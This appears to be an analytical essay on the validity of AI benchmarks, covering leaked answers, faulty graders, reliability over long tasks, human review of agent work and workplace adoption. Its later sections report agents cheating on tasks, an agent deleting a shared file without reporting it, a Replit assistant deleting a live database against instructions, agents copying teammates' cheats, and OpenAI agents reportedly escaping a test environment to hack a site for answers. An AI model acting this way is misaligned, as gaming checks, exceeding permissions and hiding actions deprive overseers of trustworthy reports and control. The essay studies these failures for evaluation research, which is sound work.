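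States trust the bar exam for people partly because exam writers try out their questions on people and keep those that separate stronger candidates from weaker ones. An article in Communications of the ACM points out that this procedure gives no guarantee for test-takers who are not human. A person who knows enough law to pass has usually also learned to notice that a client has left something out, or to ask a colleague when unsure. Examiners can leave such skills untested because in people they tend to come with the knowledge, but a language model can have the knowledge without the skills.

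Today's models would do far better than GPT-4 did in 2023, but even a perfect score would not answer this objection. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) instead proposes tests that reflect how lawyers would use the system.

### Leaked answers and faulty graders

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It contains 500 tasks, each based on a real bug report from one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code and has to write a fix. Hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after experts checked 1,699 tasks from an earlier version and removed those with obvious faults.

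In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. It examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One test, for instance, required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

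By those figures, about 82 of the 500 tasks were faulty. A model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones would score roughly 84%, so the leading models were already close to the highest score they could legitimately reach. The slowdown was therefore poor evidence that progress in programming had stalled.

The audit also found leaked answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter that the description did not specify, and in its written reasoning the model recalled that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number.

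The faulty tests lowered scores and the leaks raised them, but the two errors did not cancel out. A model that had memorized the original fix could pass a test that rejected other correct solutions, so scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark's answers. OpenAI competes on such scores and has an interest in which benchmarks people use, but Epoch AI, which runs *SWE-bench Verified* independently, also labels it as flawed. OpenAI now recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro, where the same kind of questioning found fewer and milder leaks.

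A score still has meaning when test questions have leaked into the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes from three experiments that scores reflect both memorised questions and answers and real generalisation from the training data. Models were also more sensitive to changes of wording where contamination was heavier, so rewording the questions and measuring how far the score falls may be a practical check.

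Graders can also be wrong in the model's favour. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular tests of AI agents for two kinds of validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that a positive result from the grader shows that the agent succeeded. Seven of the ten had flaws of each kind, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

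τ-bench includes a simulated airline help desk where some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse these requests. Zhu and colleagues built an agent that returned an empty response to everything, and the grader passed it on the impossible requests. It scored 38% overall, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | What the agent should do | What Zhu and colleagues report |
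|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline) | Serve customers within the rules | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Complete software jobs | An agent can score 100% without completing any |
| KernelBench | Write correct low-level code | Scores are 31 percentage points too high |
| WebArena | Carry out tasks on websites | Scores are 5.2% too high |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix bugs | 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions are wrong |

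Results like the one on SWE-Lancer show that an agent can cheat the grader, not that the leading models did. Benchmark makers can also repair such faults. Zhu and colleagues' checklist reduced the overestimate on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, by 33 percentage points. Kapoor co-wrote the paper, but anyone can rerun the agent that does nothing to check its score.

### Choosing which score to publish

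On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, so there are no fixed answers that could leak. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into ratings, giving more credit for a win over a strong opponent.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few companies had tested many unreleased variants on the site and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Each rating depends partly on luck because the number of votes is limited, so the highest of several ratings will on average be too high, even if all the variants are equally good.

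To show how much luck affects scores, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. The difference is small, equivalent to the higher-scoring copy winning about 52% of votes between the two. But if a company submitted 27 identical copies with the same margin of error as in this experiment, about 21 points, the luckiest copy would score roughly 20 points above its true level.

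LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two ratings lay within each other's margins of error, and that the paper's simulated gains of up to 100 points depended on an arbitrarily chosen spread of quality. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, fading as new votes arrive. It also said that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for. LMArena has the stronger argument about luck, because more votes do remove its effect.

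More votes cannot remove the effect of tuning a model to the voters. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the figure does not carry over directly to the site. On the site itself, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place in April 2025, and users wondered why it seemed worse than models ranked below it. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the leaderboard version may have been one that Meta had "optimized for conversationality", different from the one users could get.

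### Tests that a machine can mark

Testing a new model means marking thousands of answers, and using a program is the cheapest way to do it. About 81% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review relied at least partly on exact matches with a stored answer, while 13% used human ratings. *What are people actually doing with AI?*, a University of Sydney paper, found the same preference for automatic marking in the tests that AI companies use to present their models. Most of these tests involve coding or factual questions, and few cover collaborative uses such as editing a text.

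The preference matters more because models improve unevenly. The tasks that are easiest to test are also the easiest to train on with reinforcement learning. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark can also be optimised for. They add that some platforms are now used for both training and testing. A model can therefore become much better at benchmark-style tasks than at the rest of a job, even if no test questions leak into its training data.

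The same paper argues that benchmarks can also make models look worse than they are. An agent may fail a web task because of a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, which a human helper could solve in seconds. Cost also limits what benchmarks can test. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 to have Claude write a working C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Hundreds of tasks of that size would be too expensive for any benchmark, so average scores on many small tasks may not show what the best systems can achieve with a large budget.

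How a test is marked also affects which models rank highest. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. In a group of tests for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared format predicted agreement between two rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. For instance, one multiple-choice refusal test produced a ranking closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal tests with free-form answers.

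### Why scores rise together

Models' results on different benchmarks agree closely, which is good evidence that the scores are not mostly accidents of leaks and faulty graders. If they were, a model's result on one test would be a poor guide to its result on another. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two tests put models in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

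Researchers summarise such agreement with factor analysis or the closely related principal component analysis. They take a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and find the single weighted sum of the columns that accounts for the most variation between models. If ten benchmarks were unrelated, that sum would account for little more than a tenth of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that it accounted for 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) put the share at 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks, compared with 40% to 60% for the general factor in human intelligence tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index also relies on this agreement between benchmarks.

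The number of factors is less settled than these figures suggest. The *ADELE technical blog* lists studies that found one, two or three, depending on which models and tests they included. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI itself, describes a possible second component, which is being good at agent tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. Still, the first factor is large in all of these datasets, which anyone who thinks scores reflect only tricks specific to each test has to explain.

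A second argument is that models cannot memorise questions before they are written, yet they soon do well on new benchmarks too. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, writing with their co-authors in the paper on open-world evaluations that many successors to older, saturated benchmarks are themselves close to saturation. Leaked questions alone cannot explain that. Training on similar tasks might explain part of it, because the successors are mostly precise and easy to mark, like the tests they replaced.

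A common factor shows that something general separates the stronger models from the weaker ones, and it lets a forecaster estimate a missing score from the others. But Epoch AI warns that including models released years apart raises the correlations between scores, because such models differ on almost any task. Height and spelling are correlated in a school with pupils aged 5 to 16 for a similar reason: older children are taller and spell better. However, Desai and colleagues obtained similar results when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately, so the passage of time cannot fully explain the correlations.

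They also found that test labels can be misleading. Benchmarks of "knowledge" and "reasoning" ranked models so similarly that the two could not be told apart. Accuracy scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must pick who is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell, and a model may miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning.

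The reply needs more than agreement among tests to support a conclusion about work. A factor can reflect only what the tests in the table share. If all of them supply the necessary facts and state the goal clearly, the factor does not measure the ability to find missing facts or work out what a client wants. Lewis therefore describes the factor only as a propensity to get high scores across benchmarks.

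A high correlation between two measures also doesn't show how well models do on either one. Suppose five models score between 75% and 95% on an exam, and the same five, in the same order, draft between 40% and 80% of contracts without a serious mistake. The rank correlation is perfect, but an employer who needs 99% can't use any of them. The normal technology thesis is therefore compatible with a strong common factor. Such a factor supports the rapid-progress view's claim that improvement is broad, but it doesn't show how much closer a given gain in score brings a system to usable work.

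### Checking scores against outcomes

The direct way to find out what a benchmark score measures is to compare it with results outside the test. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) calls a score's ability to predict such results predictive validity, and distinguishes it from agreement with other tests. For example, high scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems might go with high scores on tests of common sense and still fail to predict how a system performs in use.

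*One Capability or Many?* (2026) applies both kinds of check to economic benchmarks, which are meant to represent valuable work. The structural check found a strong common factor, which accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. But two of the study's four hypotheses failed, and its subtitle reports that structural and predictive tests of validity "disagree". This evidence suggests that, even for economic benchmarks, finding a strong common factor does not remove the need to compare scores with outcomes.

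*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) contrasts strong benchmark results with disappointing deployments in industry. It suggests two possible causes besides leaks: benchmarks rarely measure how much the quality of a model's answers varies, and they don't account for how bad its worst errors are. The usual accuracy score counts every mistake equally. If two legal assistants each get 95 of 100 documents right, and one makes five typos while the other misses five filing deadlines, they receive the same score, even though the difference would matter to a law firm.

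## From passing a test to doing usable work

Anyone who hands a job to an AI agent needs to know how often it will succeed at that kind of task and whether the person who receives the work would accept it. An average score doesn't show either. If an agent fails unpredictably, someone has to check everything it does, and people usually apply more standards than a scoring program can.

### Small errors over many steps

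Suppose a job has 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the job. If the errors are independent, the agent will finish the job about 37% of the time (0.99^100). To finish nine jobs in ten, it would need to get about 99.9% of the steps right.

This calculation underestimates how often agents succeed if they can notice and repair their errors. A programming agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. If it repairs half of its errors in time, its chance of finishing the 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%, and if it repairs nine in ten, to about 90%. Errors are easiest to repair when they show up at once, as when a program crashes. An agent that has misunderstood what a client wants may not find out until the client complains.

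In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to METR's time horizons in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time.

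The same rule puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon at about a seventh and the 99% horizon at about a seventieth. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, roughly fit. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, AI would reach any given task length at 99% reliability about four years after reaching it at 50%. At the more recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the gap would be a little under two years.

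Ord has since changed his mind about the constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which statisticians use to study how long patients or machine parts survive. If t is the task's length and h the 50% horizon, the probability of success is

P = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, so with a lower k, an agent that has got through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model. This convinced Ord that his first model was probably wrong, as he writes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He puts k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table applies those values to a hypothetical worker with a 50% horizon of one hour.

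| Task length | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% | 79% | 70% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

With the same 50% horizon, people would do better than AI agents on long tasks and worse on short ones. Newer models make fewer errors overall, but Hamilton found no sign that their value of k is moving towards the human one. The difference may arise because people are better at correcting their mistakes, as both writers suggest, but Ord had earlier pointed out another possible cause. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, agents fail the hard ones early and the tasks that remain are mostly easy, so the average failure rate falls even if no agent corrects a mistake. Mixing people of different ability has the same effect on the human curve.

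The two curves give similar success rates near the middle of their range but differ much more at high reliability. For a one-hour horizon, METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 and the Weibull curve with k at 0.6 agree to within about three percentage points on tasks of two and four hours. But according to Ord, the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length that METR's curve implies. Hamilton found that each curve fitted seven of the language models better than the other did, and estimated that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Employers therefore cannot use the time-horizon data to predict when agents will be able to do day-long tasks unsupervised, and the data support neither a confident forecast of imminent automation nor one of a long delay.

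### Getting it right every time

Setting the same task repeatedly measures reliability more directly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google team arranged the questions in 136 families of four close variants and had each model answer every question six times without tools. They then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each.

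The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On average, they answered 85.8% of questions correctly on all 16 tries. The last column of the table shows what this stricter score would be if errors were independent.

| Model | Single try | All 16 correct | All 16, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
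| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

Real models score much higher than the figures in the last column because their errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of questions right in one try and 97.9% right at least once in four tries, so another attempt almost never helped. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

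Kelly and colleagues found that failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants, which makes even consistent failures hard for users to predict and work around. For the 12 best models, most families of four variants with any failure had just one troublesome question, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. A firm that tries an agent on a few typical cases could therefore miss the one it gets wrong.

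The researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the results exaggerate how often models fail at everyday requests. Comparing the models with people is also harder than the title suggests. Human raters, who worked without calculators or other tools, got 90.8% of the final questions right, less than the best models did, even though the researchers had removed every question that more than one of the four raters got wrong. The researchers did not test whether people were consistent. If errors were independent, a person with 90.8% accuracy would get all four variants right only 68% of the time, even with one try at each.

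The strict score is also rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, reached 83.4%, and its November successor reached 92.4%. Claude Fable rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2. Longer reasoning helps with arithmetic and following rules, but much less with images, which account for 73% of the wrong answers. When the researchers cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks and by 3 points on vision tasks.

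A Princeton team that includes Kapoor and Narayanan found much slower progress. In his July keynote, Narayanan said that people tend to misread rising benchmark scores as a sign that agents will soon take everyone's jobs, and that his team therefore studies what else matters for real use. For Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the answer comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They divide reliability into four parts:

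- consistency, or getting the same result when the agent repeats a task;
- robustness, or coping with reworded instructions and faulty tools;
- predictability, or having confidence that matches actual success;
- safety, or keeping the damage small when something goes wrong.

The researchers tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and the 26 airline help-desk tasks in τ-bench that had no known errors. Each agent tried every task five times. The researchers also rephrased the instructions, made tools fail at random and asked the agents to rate their own confidence.

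Over two years of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. The newer models' stated confidence came closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA it had become no better at separating successes from failures. A manager needs that distinction to decide which results to check.

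The results contrast with Google's partly because of how consistency is defined. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, Rabanser and colleagues give it a consistency score of (2p - 1)^2. Five successes or five failures out of five both score 1, while four successes score 0.36. An agent that improves from never solving a task to solving it four times in five therefore scores as less consistent. The researchers chose such measures to separate reliability from capability. A flat score means that agents are still unpredictable, but it doesn't show that the number of tasks they can be trusted with has stayed flat. Google's strict score counts only successes, and its test uses single questions, which don't require a long series of actions where something could go wrong.

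Reliability matters more when no one checks an AI system's work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that programmers have widely adopted imperfect coding assistants because a person reviews the output before it takes effect. An agent that handles refunds by itself has no such reviewer. In their view, a system that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as a replacement for a person. As an example of how much damage a single error can do, they cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

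### When people judge the same work

An automated grader checks only whether code behaves as the tests require. Software maintainers also care whether others can read the code and whether it comes with its own tests and documentation. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, each of which had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours.

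An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own hidden tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then manually reviewed 15 submissions, including four that had passed. None was ready to use. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four. That is a third of the 1.3 hours the original tasks took on average, so the agent's drafts were useful but still needed substantial work. The sample was tiny, though, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

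In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) written by five AI models. To check the maintainers' judgement, METR added 47 changes written by people that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change, and they approved only 68% of the human-written ones.

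Human judgement is thus an inconsistent standard too, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with 34% approval, for instance, gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. Some were only untidy, but others broke a different part of the program or failed to solve the problem.

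Test scores exceeded the adjusted approval rates by about 24 percentage points on average. As with the gap that Naam reported, whether this one is growing matters a great deal. METR found that approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. When METR counted only the models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a margin of error far larger than that.

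The agents also had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise the code after reading the reviewer's comments. METR thinks that better instructions might remove many of the faults, and it does not claim to have found a basic limit on what AI can do. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The study is strong evidence that test results overstated the usefulness of that generation of models, and it may help to explain why experienced developers were slower with AI in METR's 2025 trial. It provides little evidence about the size of the gap for the models of late 2026.

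### Passing the test by cheating

Some agents pass a check without doing the work. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 software environments and that each model attempts every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space on a shared storage system. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

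| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Cheating rates vary too widely to generalize about AI agents. Two of Google's models differ almost eightfold, and the best of the 20 models cheats in fewer than one run in a hundred. The 25 scenarios cannot cover every way of cheating, and a model's rate in an ordinary office could be higher or lower. InternetUA also reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers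 to a security test.

Instructions and teammates' behavior both affect whether AI agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

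The 100-step calculation assumes that failures are independent, which may not hold for firms that want to run agents in large teams. If agents copy one another's shortcuts, a single failure can spread through the team, and assigning a second agent to check the first adds less safety than it seems to. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

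### Tests built from paid work

Some researchers have tried to make tests more like jobs by taking the tasks from jobs. OpenAI's GDPval, published in autumn 2025, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with 14 years' experience on average. A typical task is to produce a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides from the files provided. Experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional in just under 48% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting about 71% for GPT-5.2.

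The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025, sets a harder standard. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed for pay, in fields such as video animation, architecture and game design. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as a finished commission. In the first round, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

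Two tests of paid work, published within weeks of each other, gave results of about 48% and 2.5%, so someone in 2025 could have cited whichever number supported the opinion they already held about AI. GDPval supplies the files and exact instructions for what to produce, and an answer can win a comparison without being ready to send to a client. The freelance projects in the other test often involve several kinds of media, and one corrupted file can make the whole delivery worthless.

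Scores on GDPval, which human experts judge, rose by more than 20 points in about three months. This is strong evidence that AI is improving on more than tests a program can mark. It is weaker evidence about whether a firm can hand over whole jobs, because GDPval leaves out finding out what the client needs and revising a draft after comments. METR has warned against treating benchmark scores as a measure of usefulness, and it suspects the warning also applies to GDPval-AA, a variant of the test. The first results from the Remote Labor Index show that agents were far from finishing commissions in 2025, but they are too old to describe the much stronger agents of late 2026.

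### One long task, examined closely

Even a freelance project is short compared with building a large piece of software. For work of that size, researchers and companies have begun to give an agent one long, real task and describe in detail what happened. Kapoor and his co-authors call these open-world evaluations. In one example, Claude wrote a C compiler.

In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its agents, running the new Gemini 3.5 Flash model, had built a whole operating system from a single prompt for $916.92 in computing fees. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, the Princeton group found that the announcement left out most of what a reader would need to judge it (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

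Google says the single prompt "ended up being many thousands of lines" long. It did not say how many attempts the prompt took to write or how closely it directed the agents. If engineers spent weeks on the prompt, the $916 covers only a small part of the cost. The agents also worked inside a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and divides up the work. Google's scaffold had specialised roles and an agent to detect cheating. Rabanser and colleagues ask whether Google tailored the scaffold so closely to this task that it would do worse on others.

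Google reported that the final run needed no human guidance or corrections, but did not define either term. It mentioned tools for restarting agents that got stuck, and an earlier run in which agents appeared to cheat, after which the team added safeguards and started again. Google did not report how many runs failed.

The critics also question how original the software was. Simple operating systems are a common student exercise, and many examples are online. Google acknowledged that the agents might have reproduced existing code but reported no check for copying. Even without direct copying, a model that saw many small operating systems in training would find it easier to write another than to write an unfamiliar program. Outsiders could not investigate because Google did not release the prompt, the code, or the record of the run.

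These objections concern the evidence, and the agents may have done everything Google said. The Princeton group credits Google for publishing the cost, which many similar reports omit. Although it supports the normal technology thesis, the group also concedes that the result adds to the growing evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck.

An open-world evaluation can show things that a benchmark cannot. The agent has to plan over days and deal with obstacles that nobody wrote into the test. People can inspect the finished product for faults that automatic checks would miss, and follow the agent's steps to find out why it failed.

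A single successful trial shows that an agent can do a task, but shows little about how often it will. If an agent succeeds one time in five and a company makes ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 89%. By publishing only that success, the company can make an agent that usually fails look impressive. In the terms of *Humanity's First Exam*, the published success measures the best a model can do, while a customer depends on what it does every time.

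Human judgement has problems too. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted, even though those changes averaged only about 17 lines. Judges of a whole operating system have far more room to disagree, especially if they work for the company that built the agent. Some safeguards would cost little compared with the run itself. A company could decide in advance what counts as human help, report every attempt, and give outside reviewers the code and logs. Repeating the task would cost more, but at $916 a run, Google could have repeated it ten times for less than $10,000.

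## How widely AI is used and how much time it saves

AI changes the economy only when people work with it, and the two sides disagree about how much they already do. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that both camps grew more confident in opposite interpretations as more evidence came in. One cause is that "adoption" can mean having access to AI, having tried it, using it every week or spending much of the day with it. People who see rapid adoption mostly cite the first two, while sceptics cite hours of use and ask what people do in that time.

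Many more American workers have used AI on the job than use it every day. According to the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 55% of workers had used AI on the job by March 2026 for at least one of 11 tasks, such as writing or looking up information. Of those users, 24% had used it every day in the previous week, 46% on some days and 30% not at all. So a little under 39% of all workers had used it that week, and about 13% had used it every day.

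Other surveys roughly agree. The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts weekly use at 39.2% for the second quarter of 2026, and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page puts daily use at 16% in August. The share of time spent using generative AI is much lower, at 5.3% of workers' hours in August, as estimated by Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which draws on the same survey as the St. Louis Fed.

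| Measure | US figure, 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who have used AI on the job | 55% | Census Bureau, March |
| Workers who used generative AI for work last week | 39% | St. Louis Fed, second quarter |
| Employees who use AI at work daily | 16% | Gallup, August |
| Working hours spent using generative AI | 5.3% | Harvard University, August |
| Working hours saved, by workers' own estimates | 2.1% | Harvard University, August |

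Most workers have used AI, but they use it for about one hour in 19.

### From 100 million users to a billion

A widely shared chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Facebook, Netflix or Spotify. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this the most misleading argument for rapid adoption. The other services had reasons to grow more slowly. A social network is of little use until a user's friends have joined, Spotify at first required an invitation, and Netflix started with a small catalogue and charged a subscription. Two months is also too short for anyone to reorganise their work. Meta's Threads grew just as fast and then disappointed. ChatGPT's growth slowed once the curious had tried it, and Narayanan and Kapoor say it took about another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million.

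ChatGPT has since grown much larger. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, puts its weekly users at more than 700 million in mid-2025. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* reports that OpenAI disclosed a billion in August 2026. The chart was still a bad argument, because nobody could have known from the first two months whether ChatGPT would follow the same course as Threads. It did not, and it is no longer accurate to describe its users as curious early adopters.

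Most of them use it lightly. In mid-2025, weekly users averaged about 25 messages a week, and over 70% of all messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier.

Narayanan and Kapoor's second case is the use of "thinking" models in ChatGPT. Almost a year after OpenAI added these models, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day, which Narayanan and Kapoor found "frankly pretty depressing". That figure went out of date almost immediately. In August 2025, days after GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that daily use had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

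GPT-5's automatic switching had made the choice for people, who had not learned a new skill in those few days. This supports the claim that products matter as much as models, but it also means that an obstacle that looks like a slow human habit may be a product fault, which a company can fix quickly.

Delegating work to AI is a better sign of serious use today. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a survey of 1,106 employed adults, 20% said AI now handled at least one task they used to give to a colleague or contractor.

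In the third case, the American Medical Association reported that most doctors used AI, but its count included software that transcribes dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11% in 2023 and 12% in 2024. AI use in health care has since risen quickly by at least one measure. In *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the consultancy Kent Applied charts Census data showing that the share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI rose from 18.1% in November 2025 to 27.6% in early October 2026, which is above the average for all businesses.

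Like the doctors' survey, that count doesn't distinguish note-taking from diagnosis. Occupational data suggest that AI use close to the patient is still rare in some jobs. In the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), only 10.4% of licensed practical and vocational nurses used generative AI at work. The rate among medical secretaries was 16.8%, although a common method of predicting AI use from job content put it at 61%. The column links low use in such jobs to privacy rules and the consequences of errors.

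### Why surveys of firms disagree

Surveys of businesses differ even more than surveys of workers. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares several and warns that there is no single adoption rate. His sources include Ramp, a corporate spending company that can see which of its customers pay for AI, and a McKinsey survey in which 36% of respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

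| Who answered | What counted as adoption | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| US employers of all sizes (Census Bureau, charted by Kent Applied) | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| US businesses in Ramp's data (Benaich) | Any payment for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| Executives in four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | Active use by the firm | 69% |
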